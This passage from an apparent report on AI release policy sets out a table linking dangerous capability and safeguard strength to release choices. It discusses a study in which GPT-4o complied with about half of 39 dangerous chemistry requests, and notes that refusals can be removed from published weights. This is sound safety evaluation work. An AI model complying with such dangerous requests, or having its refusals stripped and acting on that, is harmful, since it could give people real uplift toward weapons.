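| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Either kind of release is likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
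| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | A restricted service may be safe; publishing the weights is not | No release until the safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need to test both whether a model refuses and what it can do, even when one result is reassuring, because they have to plan ahead. If a model can't do anything dangerous, a weak safeguard does no harm yet, but developers may rely on the same safeguard for their next model. A model's abilities also matter when it always refuses, since even a strong safeguard may eventually fail.

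The decision in the table depends on a judgment about what score is acceptable. Bowen and colleagues applied the table to four models from 2024, using chemistry questions. GPT-4o answered between 70% and 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complied with about half of the dangerous written requests. It needed stronger safeguards before any release if the highest acceptable score is 60%, but could be released as it was if the limit is 80%. The test results don't determine which limit is right. The compliance rate is also imprecise because there were only 39 written requests. At 90% confidence, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

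A trial of human uplift can help set such a limit, because it links scores to what people manage to do. For now, the novice trial supports the narrow claim that the models of mid-2025, with their classifiers off, did not greatly improve beginners' chances of completing difficult laboratory work. It can't justify removing safeguards from a 2026 model. Filtering is most relevant to published weights, since it still works after someone removes a model's refusals. To rely on it, a developer would need to show that the released model lacks the knowledge, even after further training, and to consider what information users could supply.

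Refusal rates should count for much less when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights than whether to offer it as a service. If people find a way around a hosted model's refusals, the developer can change its filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, people can remove the refusals and share the modified model, and the developer can't repair the copies.
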